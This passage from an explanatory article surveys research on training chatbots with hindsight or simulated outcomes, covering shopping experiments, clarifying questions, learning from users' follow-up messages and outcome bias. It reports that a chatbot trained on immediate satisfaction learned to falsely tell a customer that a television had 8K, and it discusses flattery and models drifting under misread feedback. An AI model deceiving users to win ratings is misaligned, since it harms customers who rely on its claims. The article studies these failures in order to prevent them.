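| Response | Optimist's score in advance | Value according to the simulator | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest, you will be fine" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "Rest, and see how it goes" | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
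| "See a doctor" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the simulator, a model gains nothing by adding reassurance. But it still learns to recommend rest, because seeing a doctor would score higher only if the simulator estimated the risk at more than 13.3%. Liang and colleagues rightly argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, but training can still favour any action whose results the simulator overrates.

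### Shopping with a chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy in an online shop, where to eat and which online course to take. In the shop, a customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot can read a table with the price and eight features of each product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot.

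A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy in each and rated which had served it better. For hindsight feedback, the model compared them after learning how its purchase had turned out. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The true utility score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays twice as much as necessary scores 0.5. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

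| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback taught the chatbot to lie. In one conversation, a customer needed an 8K television, and the chatbot said that the cheapest one, at $1,010, had 8K, although its resolution wasn't stated. The customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but using it lowered utility by only 0.06, which supports the argument that an imperfect simulator can be good enough. The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

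### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten scenarios, 20 in each. Half talked to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

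| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance among these shoppers, though ten scenarios is a small sample of the things people buy. Participants also couldn't chat freely with either chatbot; they chose from a few set questions and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance.

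The utility measure ignores the product's other features and the customer's time, and it treats every unsuitable purchase as equally bad. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to leave without buying anything would have scored 0, higher than the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The researchers also gave participants their requirements, so someone who learned that the television they chose lacked 8K mostly learned that they had failed the task. People spending their own money might care less about the resolution and more about the price, or might not notice the resolution at all.

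The tasks also suit the method because the chatbot has a table containing the fact the customer needs, so the simulator has very little to predict. The experiment shows hindsight can stop a model from misreporting information it has. In the cough example, neither the chatbot nor the simulator has enough information to tell whether the user is seriously ill, and a simulated outcome can be no more accurate than the medical statistics behind it.

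Even in the simulated shop, hindsight covered only the product the customer bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so the result looked good, but never learned that the $770 model had them too. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to the partial hindsight. They also trained a version with hindsight about all three products, and its ratings and utility matched better. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn how the options they didn't choose would have turned out.

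### Judging a reply by the turns that follow

Some consequences appear within the same conversation. When a request is ambiguous, the best reply may be a clarifying question, but a rater comparing it with a complete answer sees only that the question has not helped anyone yet. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) continued the conversation before judging the reply. They used factual questions to which several people had given different correct answers, for example because "football" means different sports to different people. Simulated users, each wanting one of those answers, replied to the model's clarifying question. The model then answered each user, and the method scored the clarifying question by how many users got the answer they wanted. When a clarifying question and a direct answer scored equally, the method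 ranked the direct answer higher.

The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the simulated next turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead added four to six points. Learning when to ask was harder, and a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, well below the version that always asked. The researchers also had an answer key, and their simulated users knew exactly which answer they wanted, unlike someone who asks about a cough and does not know which advice will turn out to be right.

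Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer work, such as writing a document or a program. A language model plays the user for the next few turns, and each reply $m$ earns the expected score of the whole conversation that follows from it:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\ m,\ \text{later turns})\big]$$

The score $R$ combines success at the task with a penalty for length and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and extra computing. On maths problems, the trained model reached the right answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the same base model instructed to ask questions.

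Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the chatbots. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so looking ahead may reduce some flattery. But participants gave their ratings during the session or right after it, before they could know whether a personal statement had won its writer a place. The engagement rating is also a judgment of how a conversation reads. On a separate test, the trained model answered clear questions directly less often, 72% of the time, down from 90%.

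All of this depends on simulated users behaving like real ones. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated user with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and in every scenario it agreed with the majority about which shop was better. But shopping for a product with one stated requirement is an easy case. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user on 357 occasions when one of five AI researchers had corrected a coding agent. The simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time.

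### Learning from what users do next

Real users produce evidence too, mostly without pressing any button. Someone whose code fails often pastes in the error message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these follow-up messages as hindsight. They show the model the original conversation together with the user's next message, and check how likely it would then have been to write each word of its earlier reply. The training signal for word $y_i$ is

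$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid \text{conversation},\ \text{next message},\ \text{earlier words})}{\pi(y_i \mid \text{conversation},\ \text{earlier words})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the word. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the words after "YES" become less likely. A word whose probability falls from 20% to 5% has a signal of −1.39, and training makes the model less inclined to write it next time. When the next message changes the subject, the signal is close to zero.

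Training on 14,000 real conversations slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter model on every main test. Its score on following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short and casual answers, the model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. A user who liked being told they were right could presumably train the model to agree with them just as fast, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward misleading answers. Also, users send a follow-up message only if something prompts them to.

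*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined when users' reactions are worth learning from. Small language models worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a simulated shop, where customers knew whether they had got the right product, the models' scores rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week when the judge knew the true outcome. When the judge was another small model that read customers' reactions, it mistook polite messages such as "thank you so much for trying" for praise. Three of five models stopped buying anything after training on failed attempts like these on the first night.

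A more careful judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models between 53 and 60 for two weeks. But it accepted only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 those four models had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp could not establish.

The results were worse in customer service. Customers asked an agent to change a booking or an order, but they could not see the database that showed whether it had. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. After training on the judge's verdicts, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so customers' mistaken thanks may not explain the whole drop. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

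Kongsilp concludes that a system should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, which rules out learning from users about what economists call credence goods. The customers were all simulated and the models were tiny, but the advice doesn't depend much on either, because users' reactions can't reflect information they never had.

Kongsilp also suggests learning from actions, such as purchases, returns, edits and cancellations, but has not tested this. Politeness probably distorts actions less than ratings, since people seldom keep a television they don't want just to be polite. Actions can still mislead, as the clinic's return visits did, because a shop may have few returns either because its customers are happy or because returning things is difficult.

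### How many outcomes a company needs

Real outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose one response leads to a good result 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company must observe

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

uses of each response. Rare harms need far more. Telling a risk of two in a thousand from one in a thousand takes about 23,500 uses of each.

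Training pools thousands of outcomes, so a company doesn't need to judge each pair of responses separately. But users hardly ever receive exactly the same text, so the company has to group responses that give similar advice, and it can then no longer see the differences within each group. Simulation avoids this problem because a computer can simulate the outcome of the same response a thousand times.

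Comparing single outcomes causes a different error, which more data will not fix. A rater might see one user who followed response A, "rest, you will be fine", and one who followed response B, "see a doctor", and always prefer the better outcome. Four times out of five, the user who rested recovers easily, which beats a recovery after some trouble. Response A therefore wins 80% of the comparisons, although its true value is 0.4 and B's is 0.6. When resting leaves a serious illness untreated, A loses, but the comparison does not record how much worse its outcome was. A rater who follows the logistic choice model would pick A 49% of the time, which gets the order right but makes the responses look almost equal.

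The company can avoid this by first using the comparisons to learn a utility for each consequence, as with the longer clips discussed earlier. It can then average those utilities, weighted by how often each consequence occurs. With the observed 20% risk, it would recommend the doctor.

### Judging a decision by its luck

That calculation requires raters to judge the outcome itself. Most rating forms ask how good the response was, and people find it hard to judge the two separately. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported that people rate the same medical decision more highly when it turns out well, a tendency known as outcome bias. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023).

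Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. They all rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, it was 1.76 and 0.90. This outcome bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports the same bias in judgments of parents' decisions, in a sample of 46.

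For training, raters who respond partly to luck are a bigger problem than raters who respond to it fully. If ratings reflected only outcomes, good and bad luck would average out. But the more a rating reflects the decision instead, the more it depends on the rater's beliefs, as in ordinary RLHF. Suppose the optimist's rating after the fact is the average of the outcome's value and the score they would have given in advance. Over many users, response A then averages 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.625, still just above B's 0.6, so the company still recommends rest even though the optimist has seen every consequence. Asking "how good is this result for the user?" should work better than asking "how good was this advice?", though the participants in these studies answered only the second kind of question.

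### Late effects and shared blind spots

Hindsight also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that choices made after $N$ steps of hindsight approach those of a rater who sees everything, because the part still to come can change the difference between two responses by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible in one step. The limit shrinks quickly if later steps count for little. But if each step is a day that counts 99% as much as the day before, a month of hindsight still leaves out up to 73% of the largest possible difference. For example, a patient whose cough turns out to be lung cancer may seem to have recovered easily after a month.

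A simulator can show raters consequences that occur too late for a follow-up survey to capture. It can also show them consequences that real users would never notice, such as that an appointment was unnecessary or that a colleague caught the infection. But someone has to think to include these, and the shopping tasks included only consequences for the customer.

Training an accurate simulator on comparisons can make it less accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, began with a small language model that predicted what would happen when a robot pushed a cube past a fragile object. Its risk estimates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it on truthful judgments of which of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. Fitting these judgments with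 the logistic choice model moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation being predicted.

The cough example shows how this can happen. After "rest, you will be fine", 80% of users recover easily, 20% have an untreated illness, and nobody has a recovery after some trouble. A recovery after some trouble lies between the other two outcomes, so whichever of them happens, it is closer to what happened than the other one is. It therefore wins some comparisons even though it never happens. If all pairs come up equally often, the fitted probabilities are 66% for an easy recovery, 25% for a recovery after some trouble and 9% for an untreated illness. Resting then appears to be worth 0.62, and the simulator recommends it over the doctor.

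In the robot task, the model made the opposite error. It overestimated the danger and held back safe pushes, which reduced utility by about 3 points per decision. The average loss fell below 1 point when Shi and colleagues excluded physically impossible outcomes. A training method that accounted for how the judge chose its answers learned from the same comparisons without the distortion, but it requires knowledge of the judge's rule. The result comes from one task and one small model, though the argument behind it applies to any simulator trained this way.

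A simulator's errors are hardest to find when the chatbot and the rater share them. In the shopping experiments, the same language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. If a company's chatbot, simulator and rater all learned from similar text and underestimate the danger of a lasting cough, the simulated users will recover, the rater will approve, and nothing in the data will look wrong. Using a different model as the simulator may help. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, which gives each model outcomes that another model simulated, in case those outcomes contain knowledge the first model lacks.

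Checking against real users is more reliable. If the simulator estimates the risk of resting at 5% and the true risk is 20%, following up with a few dozen people who rested would usually reveal the error. It would not reveal a consequence that both the simulator and the follow-up leave out, such as the colleague catching the cough.
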